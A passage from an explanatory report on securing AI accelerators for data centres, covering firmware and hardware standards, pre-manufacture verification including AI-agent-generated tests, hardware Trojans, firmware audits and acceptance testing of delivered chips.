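| RAND's SL3 standard | Not stated in the workshop programme | Not stated | Subject of a talk in July 2026 |

S.O.L.I.D. gives hardware buyers the most detail after the SL5 draft. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes the S.O.L.I.D. firmware requirements. Production firmware must carry post-quantum signatures, which a future quantum computer shouldn't be able to forge. The device must prevent its firmware from being rolled back to an older version, and must report firmware measurements through a standard attestation protocol.

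Buyers need to ask for defences such as post-quantum signatures before tapeout. The first signature check runs in the boot ROM, which cannot be changed once the chip is made, so a chip whose ROM recognises only older signatures will depend on them for as long as it is in use.

S.O.L.I.D. also requires the root of trust to resist side channels and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to make it skip a check. Its system memory rules, which require hardware encryption, apply to accelerators too. The article's examples are features of Intel and AMD CPUs, so it isn't clear whether the encryption requirement covers HBM. If it does, Hopper doesn't comply, and Blackwell probably doesn't either.

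Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft is much less specific. It recommends hardware roots of trust and confidential computing but doesn't list the functions an accelerator must have. It also recommends "verification by design", which means building tests and compliance checks into a data centre from the start, so users, operators and exporters can see the results continuously.

NIST plans to follow the draft with security guidelines that build on its existing overlay for scientific supercomputers. The guidelines would cover only the computing environment, and a separate project will deal with the supply chain, so buyers don't yet have a NIST purchasing standard specific to AI accelerators.

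ETSI's specification has the broadest scope. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, it calls for secure boot, isolation between users who share an accelerator, and decryption that works only on particular hardware. It also covers logs, recovery of interrupted training, and a record of how a model was made. These requirements would help a cloud customer compare providers, but the article mentions no equivalent of SL5's tamper protection.

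RAND's SL3 work could matter to more companies than SL5, because SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders rather than the most capable states. NIST's (2026) programme for a July workshop on AI data centres lists a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", one on the SL5 overlay, and one by Tomlinson on a framework for AI data-centre standards, but gives only their titles. In the meantime, a buyer can use the SL3 measures in RAND's 2024 report.

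### Testing a design before manufacture

Engineers test a chip design in software before tapeout, while they can still correct the circuits. In simulation, they feed chosen inputs to a model of the chip and see what it does. In formal verification, they state a rule, such as "no host request ever returns protected data", and a program tries to prove it for every possible input. If the rule is right, a proof rules out flaws that simulation could miss because the chosen inputs don't trigger them. Proofs become very difficult for large designs, so engineers usually apply formal verification to small, critical parts.

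The first step is to decide what needs protection, who might attack it and which tests to run. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to use language models for this work. It describes writing test plans as one of the most practical current uses, because an engineer can easily review a plan. Researchers have also used models to write formal rules and suggest repairs, but a rule is useful only if it compiles and constrains the design.

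Hasan and colleagues tried the whole process on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from NVIDIA, separate from its data-centre GPUs. They examined one module, which receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. A system of AI agents listed what needed protection, described the threat, planned the tests and wrote the test code.

The simulation sent 31 requests from a sender without special permission. The module passed 30 of them on, and the system flagged all 30 as violations. The other request was for an address that no part of the accelerator uses. The module accepted that one too, but sent it to a dummy destination that the test didn't monitor.

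The 30 detections out of 31 are less impressive than they might seem, because all 30 violations come from a single omission. Each request has 50 bits, which hold an address, data and two control settings but don't identify the sender, so the module can't check permissions. Hasan and colleagues say this becomes a real vulnerability only if untrusted software can reach the module in a finished chip. A designer could block such software before it reaches the module, or add the sender's identity to each request and check it.

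The experiment shows that AI agents can produce tests that run and lead to a sensible repair, but not how many flaws they would miss. Measuring that would require testing the agents on designs with known, planted flaws and comparing them with human engineers on the same task. Hasan and colleagues call for better benchmarks and say engineers should trust AI output only when simulation or formal proof supports it.

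### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. It typically has a trigger, which detects a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. A Trojan in an accelerator might switch off the memory firewall when a particular 64-bit number appears in the data. Ordinary tests would almost certainly never produce that number, because trying every possible value at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

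Where the attacker inserts the Trojan determines who has a chance of finding it. If it is in a circuit block bought from another company, the chip maker's engineers can look for it before sending the design to the factory. If someone adds it at the factory, the design files are clean and tests on the design can't reveal it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass every other protection, including attestation, because the firmware and its signatures would still be genuine.

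The SL5 draft tries to prevent Trojans mainly by controlling who works on the chip. It asks chip makers to protect design and manufacturing against tampering, and calls for background checks on developers and lists of approved manufacturers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but companies can use it only if they work for the government.

Using several suppliers helps less with accelerators than with network equipment. For links between buildings, the draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different makers, so a backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic. An accelerator can't have a second layer of encryption like this because it has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Running the same job on another maker's chip could expose a Trojan that corrupts results, but not one that copies data.

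No test available to a buyer can rule out a Trojan, so the draft also limits what a Trojan could do. Hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, even if a Trojan bypasses the accelerator's own protection. The cap only helps against theft, because a Trojan can damage a model or stop the machine without sending data out.

### Firmware audits and closed code

Firmware is easier to inspect than circuits, if the maker allows it. Under S.A.F.E., an approved outside reviewer examines a device's code and hardware for flaws and publishes a report. S.A.F.E. has no pass mark, but reviewers can now check devices against S.O.L.I.D.'s requirements. If a device doesn't meet one, the reviewer records whether the device is still secure and why. A published report doesn't mean that the device met every requirement, so buyers need to read it.

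Semiconductor Engineering's article recommends two reviews, one of the architecture before tapeout and one of the implementation while engineers can still fix it. OCP doesn't require this timetable. The article also promotes a review service sold by Keysight, a test-equipment company that has an interest in more reviews. The reasoning is still sound, because a fault that takes a few meetings to fix on paper may require manufacturing the chip again if it's found in finished silicon.

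An audit applies to one version of the firmware, so each update needs its own review. The buyer should ask for the hash of the version the reviewer examined and compare it with the hash in the accelerator's attestation report. Otherwise the maker could ship a different build, by mistake or on purpose, without the buyer noticing.

Most accelerator firmware is closed, so researchers without the maker's permission can study only its behaviour, as Gu and colleagues did on the H100. Outsiders can't look for hidden commands in the code or confirm that an update fixes the flaw it targets.

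Makers generally say they keep firmware closed to protect their designs from competitors. They may also lack the right to publish code they license from other companies. Neither reason prevents a maker from showing the code to an independent reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Some also argue that publishing the code would help attackers find flaws, but secrecy offers little protection against a state, which may be able to steal the code or reconstruct it from the chip. Secrecy also stops honest researchers from examining the code.

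A maker can also publish the design of only the most sensitive part. S.O.L.I.D.'s preferred root of trust is Caliptra, an open-source design that chip makers can build into their own products. Outsiders can check the design of this component, which measures the firmware, even if the firmware stays secret. They still have to trust the factory to build the published design.

The SL5 draft requires accelerators to accept only firmware signed by the maker. This keeps out an attacker who controls the host, but it also prevents owners from installing firmware they have inspected and built themselves. The draft does not resolve this conflict. If a chip required signatures from both the maker and the owner, the owner could block updates, and the host still could not bypass the maker. This requirement would have to be in the design before tapeout.

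### Acceptance checks on delivery

A buyer gets a last chance to reject an accelerator when it arrives. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of each purchase to see whether the security features work:

- **Memory isolation:** try to read protected memory from the host with full administrator privileges. Every attempt should fail.
- **Attestation:** request a report and verify it in full, as before a key release.
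- **Firmware checks:** try to load firmware with no signature, and a signed copy with one byte changed. The accelerator should reject both.

The buyer should also try loading an old firmware version that the maker signed, since a chip without rollback protection will accept it. The isolation test should include attempts to write to the GPU's control registers, which the H100 researchers didn't try.

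These tests work well on a sample because a design fault affects every chip of the same model. Sampling is less reliable for detecting targeted tampering, which may affect only a few chips. If an attacker has altered 8 chips in a shipment of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 8 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and the inspector would still have to recognise the change.

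To detect tampering and counterfeits, the draft calls for physical inspection before first use and periodically afterwards, including X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. An X-ray may show an extra component on a board or inside a package, but is very unlikely to show a few altered transistors among billions. Attestation helps more against counterfeits, because the buyer can automatically check a report from every chip and compare the chip's identity with the maker's shipping list.

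The contract should state what happens if a sample fails. A buyer who has already built a data centre around one accelerator may have no practical alternative, and the maker will know this. Testing early production chips before the main order ships would give the buyer a better chance of getting the fault fixed.
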